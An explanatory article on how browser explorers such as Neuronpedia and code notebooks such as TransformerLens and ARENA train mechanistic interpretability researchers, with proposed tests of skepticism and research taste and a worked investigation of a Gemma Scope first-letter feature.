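# Browser explorers and code notebooks as training for interpretability researchers

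## The tools, the courses and the basic ideas

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research in which people read and alter the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. Most of the work is on language models, the networks behind chatbots, which take in text and predict what comes next. People who want to join the field usually start with a browser explorer or a notebook. A browser explorer is a website where visitors can view, search, test and alter a model's internals without writing code. Neuronpedia is the main example. A notebook is a document that combines runnable code with text and plots, so a learner can run an experiment, change a line and run it again.

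People can study the same models with browser explorers or code notebooks, and they often reach the same findings. Anyone who teaches or hires researchers also cares whether someone who has spent a month on either can tell a sound result from one that is appealing but wrong.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Engineers train a language model instead of writing the rules it follows. They start with random weights, the network's adjustable numbers, and a training procedure makes small changes to billions of them until the predictions improve. Northeastern University's *Week 2*, a set of course notes on steering, explains that no one assigned a job to any single neuron (one of the network's small computing units), so a neuron's role can be arbitrary, redundant or a mixture of several unrelated ones.

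But researchers can read the intermediate results. A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that learners still use because it runs on a laptop, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per list. The five tokens of "The cat sat on the" produce 60 lists, or about 46,000 numbers. In larger models, a single list can have more than 12,000 numbers.

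Many researchers hypothesize that concepts correspond to directions in this space of numbers. To find how strongly a concept is present, a researcher multiplies each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the direction and adds up the products. If the lists had only two entries and the direction for "medicine" were (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (2, 1) would have strength 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. An activation of (4, −3) has entries of larger magnitude, but its strength would be 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0.

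A model seems to need far more concepts than there are numbers in its activation vector. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model stores concepts in overlapping directions, and that the resulting interference is tolerable because few concepts occur together. The Northeastern notes place three concepts in two dimensions, at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). If only the third concept is present at strength 1, the readings along the other two directions are still 0.71 each. With thousands of dimensions, a model can fit many more directions with much less overlap, but some false readings remain.

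A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to pull the overlapping directions apart. In its simplest form it has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation *a* into a much longer list *f*, and sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum, *â* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*, where each *d* is a fixed direction and *c* a constant. Training minimises

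‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …),

which is the squared error of the copy plus a penalty on the total amount of activity, with λ setting the balance between them. In the Northeastern example an activation of 768 numbers becomes a list of 16,384, nearly all of them zero for any given token. The directions *d* are the SAE's features, and a feature fires on a token when its entry in *f* is above zero. A word in a hospital report might come out as four parts of a "medical terms" direction, two parts of a "plural noun" direction and small amounts of a few dozen others. The formula rewards accurate copying and low activity. Nothing in it refers to meaning, so a person has to find out afterwards whether a direction matches a human concept.

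The usual place to start is a feature dashboard, a page that summarises one feature. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a dashboard shows the texts on which the feature fires most strongly, statistics on how it fires, and the output words it makes more or less likely. Many dashboards also have an automatic label, which Neuronpedia produced by giving a language model the strongest examples and asking it what the feature was about. The label is therefore a guess from a small sample at the extreme end of the feature's range.

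### Changing the numbers

Reading activations can show that a feature and a topic occur together. To learn whether the model uses the feature, researchers change the computation and check whether the output changes.

Steering is the simplest intervention. The researcher adds a direction *v* to the activation *a* while the model is running, giving *a*(new) = *a* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. In the Northeastern class, students pick a feature that seems to respond to humour, add it at strengths from 0.5 to 5, and ask the model "What's a banana?" They then try a strength of −1 to see whether the answer gets less funny. Students also make their own directions without an SAE by averaging the activations on prompts that contain a concept and subtracting the average on prompts that lack it.

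Ablation removes part of a model's computation. The introductory example for nnsight, a Python library, sets the output of GPT-2's first layer to zero while the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The example demonstrates the code well but would be nearly worthless as an experiment. The output of a GPT-2 layer carries everything the model has computed about the prompt up to that point, so zeroing it erases the prompt, and a wrong answer afterwards would not show where the model keeps the fact about Paris. Ablation is informative when the removed part is small and the researcher also knows the effect of removing another part of the same size.

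In activation patching, the researcher replaces an activation instead of deleting it. For example, the researcher runs the prompt "The Great Wall is in", stores the activation at one layer for the last word, and inserts it at the same place in a run of "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the prediction moves from Paris towards China, that activation carried information about which landmark the sentence was about. If nothing changes, the information was elsewhere at that stage. The inserted activation comes from a real sentence, so the model stays closer to its normal range than it does after a deletion.

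An attribution graph is a diagram whose nodes are features and whose arrows are estimates of how much each feature contributed to others and to the final word. In a standard example, the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, runs from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced free software for making such graphs, describes them as only a partial view of a model's steps. The software therefore also lets users change a feature's value and check whether the output changes as the graph implies.

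### Browser explorers in late 2026

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Its founder, the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, soon turned it into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players described what neurons responded to, and a language model scored their descriptions. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, reports that players wrote more than 10,000 descriptions, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The scores don't show whether players became better at judging neurons, but the game was probably the closest Neuronpedia has come to a training exercise, because players repeatedly guessed and received a score.

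Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it addressed only part of one research question. Neuronpedia then moved to hosting data and tools for research groups, with direction from the interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom. On 31 March 2025, Lin published its source code and more than four terabytes of data: 11 models, over 60 million features and similar directions, and over three billion recorded activations. A research group can now run a private copy and load its own model.

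By late November 2026 Neuronpedia held more than five terabytes of data and listed over forty models, from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek V4 Flash. Anyone can download the weights of these models, but the site has none of the strongest commercial systems, so learners cannot use it to look inside them. The largest additions include Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and related networks from Google DeepMind. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has more than 64 million features across ten Gemma 3 models.

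Besides features, Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists 8.6 million individual neurons and more than 36,000 attention heads, which move information between tokens. Visitors can steer models and generate attribution graphs for their own prompts without installing anything. Several newer tools go beyond SAEs. The Jacobian Lens displays concepts active in a model at each token, natural language autoencoders turn activations into English sentences, and the Assistant Axis tracks how far a chat model has drifted from its usual persona. The site adds tools and data often, which matters to anyone planning a course around it. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced seven rounds of additions between January and mid-October 2026.

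Workbench is a smaller explorer from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project with funding from the US National Science Foundation. NDIF runs large open models on shared computers so that researchers can study them remotely. It opened Workbench to the public on 10 October 2025, inviting users to explore a 405-billion-parameter model without writing code. A central tool is the logit lens, which decodes the activation at a middle layer as though it came from the last layer. In an example from Northeastern University's *Week 1*, the prompt is "Miles Davis plays the", and successive layers decode to "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and finally "trumpet".

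Workbench is also more closely tied to teaching than Neuronpedia is. The Northeastern course uses it for an in-class exercise that requires no programming, and *NDIF*, a 2026 conference poster from the same university, lists teaching and rapid exploration as Workbench's two purposes. In May 2026 an outside contributor proposed guided introductory pages on the logit lens and on interventions (skysneakers, 2026, *Edu logit lens*).

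An explorer stays online only as long as someone pays for its servers. The interpretability company Goodfire once offered a similar site for Meta's Llama 3. According to a notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company had retired the demonstration and its programming interface as of February 2026.

### Notebooks, code libraries and ARENA

A notebook can also open in a browser, through services such as Google's Colab that run it on a remote computer. Unlike an explorer, it shows the experiment as text that the learner can read, edit or delete. Most interpretability notebooks use a few free Python libraries.

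TransformerLens loads a language model and gives access to its activations. A user can store any of them, or add functions that edit, remove or replace them during a run, which covers steering, ablation and patching. Neel Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic because he was frustrated with the existing public tools, and partly to help newcomers into the field. The current generation dates from April 2026. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that earlier versions rebuilt each model inside the library, whereas the new one wraps the original code and supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models at release. The old loading function adjusted a model's weights by default, and the new one does not. A learner who follows an older tutorial with the new loader may therefore see internal numbers that differ from the printed ones, although the model and its predictions are the same.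 A compatibility setting restores the old behaviour.

SAELens, now in version 6, can train a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) or load a published one and apply it to activations from any source. Its standard example encodes activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each a list of 2,304 numbers, into about 16,000 features, then decodes those features into an approximate copy of the activations. A learner who runs both steps can measure how much information the SAE loses, which a feature dashboard does not emphasize.

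The third library, nnsight, reached version 0.8.4 in November 2026. It works with any network written in PyTorch, a common Python framework for machine learning. Inside a block of code, the user writes ordinary Python to read or overwrite any of the model's intermediate values, in the order the model computes them. With one added setting, the same experiment runs on NDIF's computers, so a student can use a model far too large for their laptop.

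ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is the best-known course built on notebooks of this kind. It describes itself as a four-to-five-week machine-learning bootcamp with a focus on AI safety, and it teaches in person in London. The eighth edition, which ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026, spent one of its five weeks on transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and mechanistic interpretability. The other weeks covered neural network basics, reinforcement learning, evaluations and a final project. The notebooks form an exercise curriculum, an ordered set of tasks with automatic tests and model solutions. ARENA publishes the material for independent study, so far more people can use it than attend the course.

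### Who makes the choices

The tools for learners who click and learners who code now overlap. Every feature page on Neuronpedia has a machine-readable version, and Neuronpedia offers all its functions through an API and through Python and TypeScript libraries. Authors can embed live dashboards in their own pages, as Google PAIR does at the end of an interactive article on SAEs, and notebooks can display them too. *SAE Lens* points users to a companion library that generates dashboards from code.

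Browser explorers and code notebooks share much of their underlying software. Chanin and colleagues note that one organisation maintains both SAELens and Neuronpedia, and by January 2026 the website was running several of its models through nnsight. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) released the site's current engine in August as a library for use in anyone's code or by anyone's AI agent. Anthropic's circuit tracing tools came out in both forms on the same day, as a page on Neuronpedia and as a code library with a demonstration notebook. In the Northeastern class on humour, students spend about half an hour finding and examining a feature on Neuronpedia, then load the same feature into a Colab notebook to steer a model with it.

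The important difference for training is who chooses the data, the measurement and the comparison. In one Northeastern exercise, students reproduce a finding by Wendler and colleagues (2024) that when some models translate from French to Chinese, the logit lens decodes the middle layers to English words. Students can see this pattern in Workbench within minutes, and it suggests that the model thinks in English. The Northeastern notes then give two other possible explanations. The decoding step may favour English because the model was trained mostly on English, or the pattern may come from how the model splits text into tokens. The heatmap alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so students have to design an experiment that would, deciding what else to measure and what to compare it with.

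Applied to the common ways of learning, this gives a less tidy picture than "explorers are passive and notebooks are active".

| Activity | Who chooses the data | Who chooses the measurement | Who chooses the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a feature dashboard | Whoever computed the dashboard | The site's designers | The site's designers, if there is one |
| Testing one's own sentences in an explorer | The learner | The site's designers | The learner, if a control sentence comes to mind |
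| Completing an exercise notebook | The exercise's author | The exercise's author | The exercise's author |
| Writing a notebook from an empty page | The learner | The learner | The learner |

A person who fills in the missing lines of a prepared notebook may make fewer experimental decisions than one who types twenty awkward sentences into an explorer, looking for counterexamples to a label. The table is inferred from how the tools work, and it does not establish that making more choices improves judgement. A beginner with an empty notebook may repeatedly choose badly, with nobody to point it out.

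The popularity of explorers is also weak evidence of their value for teaching, because their makers built them mainly to speed up research. Neuronpedia sums up its purpose as "Researchers do research. We accelerate them", and it takes over the visualisation, hosting and tooling. This suits a working scientist, who already knows which comparisons to make and wants the routine parts done quickly. A trainee may learn from doing some of those routine parts, or they may be drudgery that keeps a beginner from the interesting questions.

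Practitioners disagree about whether explorers, notebooks or a mix of the two build skepticism and research taste, or mostly make people familiar with results that others have found. Skepticism here means the habit and ability of checking whether an attractive result is false, and research taste means judgement about what is worth pursuing. No known study directly compares the two kinds of tool on this question.

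## What a trained researcher should be able to do, and how to test it

Training in interpretability can produce familiarity, technical fluency, skepticism and research taste. These are easy to mistake for one another, but a learner can be strong in one and very weak in another.

### Four outcomes

Familiarity means being able to recognise and restate known findings and methods. Someone who has it but lacks technical fluency can explain superposition and remembers that the logit lens can decode English words from a model's middle layers as it translates. But they cannot find out whether the pattern holds in another model on twenty new sentences. They may not know how to extract the activations, or they may read them at the wrong token without noticing.

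Technical fluency means being able to run a standard experiment correctly without a template. Someone with fluency but little skepticism can write working code in an afternoon. They repeat the patching experiment with the Great Wall and the Eiffel Tower, see the prediction change, and announce that they have found where the model stores facts about landmarks. Their numbers are correct, but the conclusion has almost no support because they tried only one pair of prompts and ran no controls. They did not patch the neighbouring positions, or insert an activation from an unrelated sentence to see whether it disturbs the answer just as much.

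A skeptical researcher runs the controls on a claim, keeps it if it passes, and drops it if it fails. Without taste, that researcher may still spend two months proving that a feature in GPT-2 Small fires on semicolons in legal text, which is true but affects nobody's next decision. A researcher with taste would have dropped that question on the first day, or noticed an odd exception in the data that was worth the two months.

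The four abilities don't strictly build on one another. A senior researcher can choose good experiments for a team years after giving up coding. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests these skills separately from coding by having a human expert or an AI model design experiments and interpret the results, while the same coding agent implements all the experiments. The test covers eight machine-learning problems, and 24 experts took part.

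The transcripts suggest that a researcher can also experiment efficiently without being skeptical of the results. Training the same network twice from different random starting points gives slightly different scores. The strongest human experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. The AI model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, although it used its computing budget about as efficiently as the best human on each problem.

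### Why taste comes slowly

Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has mentored many newcomers. He describes research taste as the intuitions and judgement that guide open-ended decisions throughout a project, such as which problem to take on, which anomaly to pursue and which experiment will give a clear answer. Taste draws on gut feeling, but also on an explicit understanding of models and methods, a sense of what the field needs, and enough conviction to get through setbacks. He thinks talent helps, but that people mostly acquire taste through experience.

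Nanda bases his argument about speed on the idea that people learn by acting and then finding out whether they were right. A bug in an experiment often shows up within minutes. It can take hours or days to learn whether an experiment was well designed, weeks to learn whether dropping a line of work was wise, and months to learn whether the original idea was good. A full-time learner might therefore get hundreds of corrections to their code in half a year, but only one or two to their choice of project. Nanda compares learning from so few corrections to training a neural network on very little data.

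He also warns that novices often become convinced of a research direction well before they learn to doubt bad ones, so a beginner's excitement is poor evidence that an idea is good. Nanda thinks it can be useful to pursue a favourite idea once or twice and watch it fail. He advises beginners to put taste aside at first and practise skills that give faster feedback.

All of this is a practitioner's opinion. *A Model of Research Skill*, an essay that draws on interviews with successful researchers, also suggests that research gives worse feedback than programming, but Nanda was one of the people interviewed, so the essay is not independent support. The argument is also limited because fast feedback trains only the skill it is about. An automatic test can show a learner within seconds that a function returns the right numbers, but a hundred such tests may teach nothing about whether the numbers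 support a claim.

Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, defines research taste more narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), as roughly the ability to choose good problems. He agrees that slow feedback is the problem, and says a researcher gets only a few real tests of taste a year. He suggests collecting much more feedback that is easier to get but noisier, for example by asking a mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10 and discussing the disagreements. Nanda recommends similar exercises and credits Olah for the inspiration.

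Olah gives more weight to the possibility that everyone around the learner is wrong. Taste depends heavily on a person's collaborators and adviser, so one of his exercises is to list how the community's taste has failed over the past few years. Other researchers whose replies he published go further. Christian Szegedy wrote that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from respected mentors, and that most of his best work was on ideas everyone had at first called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov told junior researchers not to listen to advisers at all, while admitting that this advice could also apply to his own. Olah saw some truth in Szegedy's view but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

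This disagreement affects how to test taste. If mentors judge well, a learner's agreement with a mentor is a quick and reasonable measure, but if the whole community is following a fad, learners score well by following it too. Comparing a learner's judgement with experimental results avoids that problem, at least for questions that an experiment can settle.

### Testing familiarity and fluency

The tests described from here on are proposals. No one is known to have tried them as a set on people learning interpretability.

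Recall questions are enough to test familiarity. A week or two after the training, the examiner asks learners to explain, without notes, what a sparse autoencoder does, what information an automatic label is guessed from, and why activation patching disturbs a model less than deletion does. The delay gives learners time to forget some of what they remember only because they just read it. Open questions are better than multiple choice because learners can recognise an answer they could not have produced.

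To test technical fluency, the examiner gives the learner an empty notebook, a small model, the library's documentation and a question with a known answer, such as "At which layers does the last token of 'The Eiffel Tower is in' carry the information that leads to Paris?" The learner has three hours to run the experiment, without a template or an AI assistant. The examiner then compares the learner's numbers with those from a reference run.

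The task should differ from the standard tutorials in at least one way that makes copied code give wrong results. For example, the two prompts could have different lengths, so that the same position number refers to different words. Memorised code will then patch the wrong word and still produce a plausible plot, so the learner has to understand the method well enough to match the words by meaning.

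### Sorting true findings from planted false ones

To test skepticism, the examiner prepares twenty short findings about a model, ten true and ten false, and gives learners access to the model to investigate them. The false findings should be as attractive as the true ones. They could include a feature whose label fits its strongest examples but few of its weaker ones, a steering effect that a random direction of the same size also produces, or a patching result that holds only for the one pair of prompts in the write-up. The examiner checks all twenty thoroughly beforehand and does not tell learners how many are false.

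The score must count both the false findings a learner accepts and the true ones they reject. If it counted only the false findings they caught, someone who rejected everything would get full marks. In *My Research Process*, Nanda estimates that a lack of skepticism makes at least half of all papers basically useless, but he also warns against being too skeptical to explore promising ideas that lack proof.

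| Learner | False findings caught | True findings rejected | Correct out of 20 | Catch rate minus wrongful rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each finding | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 17 | 0.7 |
| Rejects almost everything | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 11 | 0.1 |
| Rejects everything | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Believes everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 | 0 |

Of the top two learners, one rejects almost everything and the other checks each finding. The first accepts only one of the ten true findings, which would leave a researcher little to build on. The second accepts nine true findings and two false ones. The first can still look more rigorous because they accept nothing false.

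The ranking depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The careful learner accepts two more false findings than the near-total rejecter and rejects eight fewer true ones, so the near-total rejecter ranks higher only if accepting a false finding is more than four times as harmful as rejecting a true one. That may be so just before a company relies on a result to release a model, but it rarely is early in a project, when researchers can still catch the mistake with a second experiment.

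Ten findings of each kind are enough to identify the extremes in the table but not to rank people of similar skill. A learner who catches 80% of false findings in the long run would still catch six or fewer out of ten about one time in eight. The examiner should also ask for the evidence behind each verdict, because guessing gets half the verdicts right on average.

Another limit of a sorting exercise is that it tells people to look for false findings, so it tests whether they can find them but not whether they habitually look. Nanda's essay points out that people don't notice their own lack of skepticism, which "just feels like doing research." A second, unannounced test could check for the habit. The examiner plants a fault in the data for an ordinary assignment, such as a set of "neutral" sentences that are all much shorter than the others, and sees who finds it without being prompted.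 Afterwards the examiner tells everyone about the fault so that nobody goes on believing the result.

### Forecasting experiments

Part of research taste is knowing what an experiment will probably show, because an experiment with a foregone conclusion wastes time. In the proposed test, learners read descriptions of experiments that nobody has run yet and estimate the probability of a stated result. For example, they might estimate how likely it is that removing a given feature will lower the probability of the correct answer by at least ten percentage points.

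The Brier score turns these forecasts into a number. The examiner records 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts this outcome from the forecast, squares the difference and averages the squares. Suppose a learner gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the second one fails to occur. The score is

[(0.9 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)² + (0.6 − 1)²] / 3 = (0.01 + 0.64 + 0.16) / 3 = 0.27.

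Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Answering 0.5 every time requires no knowledge and scores 0.25, so this learner did slightly worse than that despite leaning the right way on two of three events. Most of the learner's score came from a confident mistake on the second event, where a forecast of 0.6 would have lowered the score to about 0.18.

A low score is impressive only if it beats the score a simple rule would get. If 80% of such experiments succeed, someone who answers 0.8 every time scores about 0.16 without reading any of the descriptions. A good forecaster can also score badly by luck. If a learner says 70% for each of twenty experiments, and each does have a 70% chance of success, there is still about a one in nine chance that the learner scores worse than someone who always answers 0.5. A useful test therefore needs many more than twenty forecasts, perhaps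 spread over a whole course.

The examiner should choose the experiments and the thresholds. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) shows what can happen when forecasters choose their own. Six AI models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments. For each one, the model set a threshold for the result and stated the probability of passing it. A separate agent then attempted all the experiments. The forecasts scored 0.192 on average, against 0.240 for a rule that used only the pass rate on the other papers.

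But the pass rates depended heavily on the threshold each model had chosen. Four of the proposals tested essentially the same claim, and reviewers judged that all four results supported it. Three passed with a threshold of 5 percentage points, while the fourth failed with a threshold of 8. The models also tended to rank safe experiments first. Their top choices passed 47% of the time and their bottom choices 29%. A trainee could deliberately get a good score by proposing only experiments with obvious outcomes. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show how often people would do this.

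Evidence from human researchers suggests that examiners should keep their expectations low. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed 25 language-processing researchers descriptions of two competing ideas and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair, and the majority was right on 22, about as many as guessing would get. Using only the best-scoring researcher on each topic raised the total to 27, but that figure is inflated because the study chose those researchers by their scores on the same 45 pairs.

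The outcomes were partly predictable. A language model trained on thousands of earlier comparisons got 29 of these 45 pairs right, and 77% of a much larger set. The 45 pairs were unusually difficult, and none of this was a test of interpretability. Still, a trainee who forecasts no better than chance may be no worse than many published researchers. Experienced interpretability researchers should take the same test to provide a baseline for trainees.

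Some experiments are also nearly unpredictable. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each to estimate how much of the outcome was random variation, and an examiner could do the same and remove the experiments whose results are mostly random. The test can also measure openness to correction if learners forecast half of the experiments, see the results, and then forecast the other half. Those with some taste should improve, or at least stop repeating the same mistake.

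### What forecasts leave out

A good forecaster can still work on trivial questions. Predicting that a semicolon feature fires on semicolons earns the same score as predicting something that would change how people monitor AI models. The score also doesn't measure how much an experiment teaches. In Kanke's study, half of the technically sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the idea under test, and a fifth of those that passed were inconclusive.

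A forecasting test also gives the learner the question, the experiment and the measurement, but choosing these is much of the work in ordinary research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, two AI models had to decide for themselves what counted as progress, and their efficiency fell by roughly half. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance.

Importance is harder to score because no experiment settles it. *TastyBench* measures it by how quickly a paper gathers citations, which is easy to count but rewards fashionable topics along with important ones. Another option is to ask experienced researchers, but they may rarely agree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers rated 135 research proposals. When two of them independently compared the same pair, they preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

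As a partial solution, each learner could write five project proposals, with a page on why each answer would matter. Several researchers who do not know the writers would rate the proposals, discuss their disagreements and rate them again. The examiner would keep the proposals and return to them a year later, when other people may have tried some of the ideas. This is slow, but Nanda's argument implies that any direct test of problem choice will be slow.

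### Why confidence ratings are a poor substitute

Asking learners how confident they feel takes far less work than any of these tests, and courses including ARENA do it. The ratings help identify people who feel lost, but they are weak measures of the four outcomes, for a different reason in each case.

Learners can easily mistake familiar material for material they could explain, so their confidence can exceed their recall. A learner who has completed a notebook with most of the code already in place can hardly know how they would do without that code. People who lack skepticism do not notice the checks they have skipped. If Nanda is right about novices, they grow confident in research ideas before they develop the judgement to justify that confidence. Good teaching could even lower learners' self-ratings, because a learner who has just discovered five ways a patching experiment can mislead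 has reason to feel less sure than before.

There is little direct evidence for these arguments. The closest comes from Baig and colleagues, who also asked their researchers to rate their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Before any discussion, judgements made with strong confidence matched those of other researchers 59% of the time, compared with 56% for weak confidence. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, the figure for strong confidence was 68%, while those for medium and weak confidence stayed near or below 50%.

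So researchers' confidence was barely informative before a colleague had challenged it, and somewhat informative afterward. The study measured whether researchers agreed, not whether they were right, and its participants had six months to four years of experience. Beginners who rate themselves at the end of a course have usually practiced less and been challenged less.

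## Investigating one feature in a browser explorer

An hour is enough to investigate whether a given feature detects words beginning with S. The question is less trivial than it looks, because a language model receives "sailor" as a token number with no letters in it and can identify the first letter only if it learned it from its training text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that detect first letters in Gemma 2 2B, while studying why such features miss some of the words they seem to detect. In one SAE, the main S feature was number 6510.

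That SAE belongs to Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's 2024 collection for the Gemma 2 models. It reads the activations after layer 3, which is the fourth of 26 because the numbering starts at 0. It has 16,384 features, and about 59 of them fire on a typical token. Neuronpedia has a dashboard for feature 6510.

### Finding the feature

Most people would start by searching for a description, such as "words starting with S", and the site returns features whose automatic labels have a similar meaning. Feature 6510 is unlikely to come up, because its label is "references to specific theories or methods in a scientific context". Other features look like better matches, such as one in layer 8 of the same model labeled "occurrences of the letter 's' and its variants". But Neuronpedia lists K, G, s, P and C as the outputs that feature promotes most, so it may have more to do with single letters in general.

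The learner has to decide how far to trust a label, but the site's operators have already chosen which model writes it and what information that model gets. GPT-4o mini wrote the label for feature 6510. The labelling method uses a format described by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, in which the model gets a list of tokens and how strongly the feature fired on each. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, points out that this method leaves out the words the feature promotes, which are often a good clue, and introduces a newer method that includes them. Labels also vary with the labelling model. For one feature in layer 24, Neuronpedia shows labels from three models: "words beginning with specific letter combinations or sounds", "Two or three letter word beginnings", and "clins, splurges, PlGF, class, names".

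The learner can also search by example, by typing a sentence full of S words. The site runs the sentence through the model and lists the features that fire on each token. A slider hides features that fire on a large share of all text, because Neuronpedia treats them as noise. The slider is at 0.75% on the search page for this SAE, and feature 6510 fires on 1.711% of tokens, so it stays hidden until the learner moves the slider.

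Anyone who knows a feature's number can go straight to that feature. Chanin and colleagues found this feature's number by writing code. They trained a simple classifier to recognise first letters from the model's activations, then looked for the feature whose direction was closest to the classifier's. A learner who starts from their number skips one of the harder parts of the investigation.

### Reading strong and weak examples

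The dashboard shows short texts with the feature's firings highlighted, strongest first. For feature 6510, the site took these texts from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, in a public collection of prose, code and other material. The passages total about 4.7 million tokens, and the feature fired on 1.711% of them, or roughly 81,000 times. The twenty strongest examples would be about one in 4,000 of those firings. Learners can choose how far down the list to read, but the site has already selected and ranked the texts.

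Chanin and colleagues copied some of the strongest examples for two L features in another Gemma Scope SAE from the dashboards. One feature appears to respond to lowercase l and the other to capital L. The lowercase examples include "la" in the middle of "naplaćuje" and "li" at the end of "Søli". Neither word begins with L, but the model had split both into tokens, and "la" and "li" are tokens that begin with L. A learner who notices this should change the question about 6510 from words to tokens beginning with S. They should also check capitals and lowercase separately, since one feature may not cover both.

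The weaker examples matter because most firings are weaker than the ones at the top. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes how Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim deal with this by reading examples from several bands of strength. They study individual weights in a small OpenAI model, but the method works just as well for features. A learner could take ten examples each from the top, the middle and near the bottom, and count how many of the highlighted tokens in each group begin with S. If the count drops from ten to four, "detects S" describes only the strong firings. If the page has too few weak examples, the learner can paste in ordinary paragraphs and look for faint highlights.

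### Checking the firing rate and promoted words

The ten output words that feature 6510 promotes most are SPS, SRA, SBA, SN, SCS, SMC, SAK, SAC, Snyder and SBATCH. All of them begin with S and none suggests scientific theories, which is the first clear sign on the page that the label is wrong.

The list needs careful interpretation, however. The site calculates it by comparing the feature's direction directly with the model's output vocabulary, which skips the 22 layers in between. The list is also about what the feature makes the model more likely to write, whereas the question is what the feature responds to. Nine of the ten entries are strings of capitals, so the learner has to consider whether the feature is mainly about abbreviations.

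The firing rate puts a rough upper limit on how many S tokens the feature could fire on. About 6% or 7% of words in ordinary English prose begin with S. The share among tokens is probably lower, because punctuation and code are also tokens. If it is 4%, a feature that fires on 1.7% of tokens would miss more than half of the S tokens, even if it never fired on anything else. The 4% is a guess, but the learner can replace it by counting S tokens in a few similar passages.

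Other features are easier to interpret. One in layer 2 of GPT-2 Small promotes "Course", "course", "COUR" and "courses", and Neuronpedia lists its firing rate as 0.022%, about one eightieth of the S feature's. It still has two labels, "phrases containing the word 'course'" and "references to academic courses". Only the first label implies that the feature fires on "Of course I'll come", and the learner can check in seconds whether it does.

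### Typing in test sentences

Every feature page has a box where visitors can type their own text and see where the feature fires. Here learners have to produce their own evidence instead of relying on what the site supplies. Test words are more useful if competing explanations predict different results for them. Typing ten S words and seeing the feature fire on all of them is weak evidence, because several explanations predict that result.

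| Test word | Begins with the letter S | Begins with an "s" sound | Is a capitalised abbreviation | Contains an S anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sailor | fires | fires | silent | fires |
| sugar | fires | silent | silent | fires |
| city | silent | fires | silent | silent |
| basket | silent | silent | silent | fires |
| NASA | silent | silent | fires | fires |

Each column has a different pattern, so five words are enough to separate these four explanations if the feature behaves consistently. The learner should put every word in the same sentence, such as "They wrote ___ on the card", which has no S of its own. They should also check how the model splits each word into tokens, because a rare word may contain a token that begins with S even though the word does not.

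The designers of this type of SAE chose to have a feature fire only when its value reaches a threshold set during training, with anything lower becoming zero. When a feature doesn't fire on a token, its value may have been just below the threshold or far below it, and the highlighted text looks the same in both cases.

Neuronpedia saves searches and steering runs so that people can reload and share them, but it does not save single tests on a feature, so learners need to write those results down themselves.

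### Steering and tracing

The test box shows when the feature fires, and steering can show whether the feature's direction affects the output. According to Neuronpedia's *Steering* guide, the learner clicks a button on the dashboard, sets a strength with a slider and sends a message, and the page shows the normal and steered replies side by side. By default, the site steers by simple addition.

The learner's main decision is what to ask the model. An open request such as "Tell me a story" tests whether the direction makes the model write more S words, which is separate from detecting them. *A is for Absorption* uses more suitable prompts, which give a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and end with "dog has the first letter:". If the normal answer is D and the steered answer is S, the direction can change the model's answers about spelling. The learner should set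 the temperature to 0 to remove random variation between replies. They should also steer with an unrelated feature at the same strength, because disturbing the model in any direction might produce the same change.

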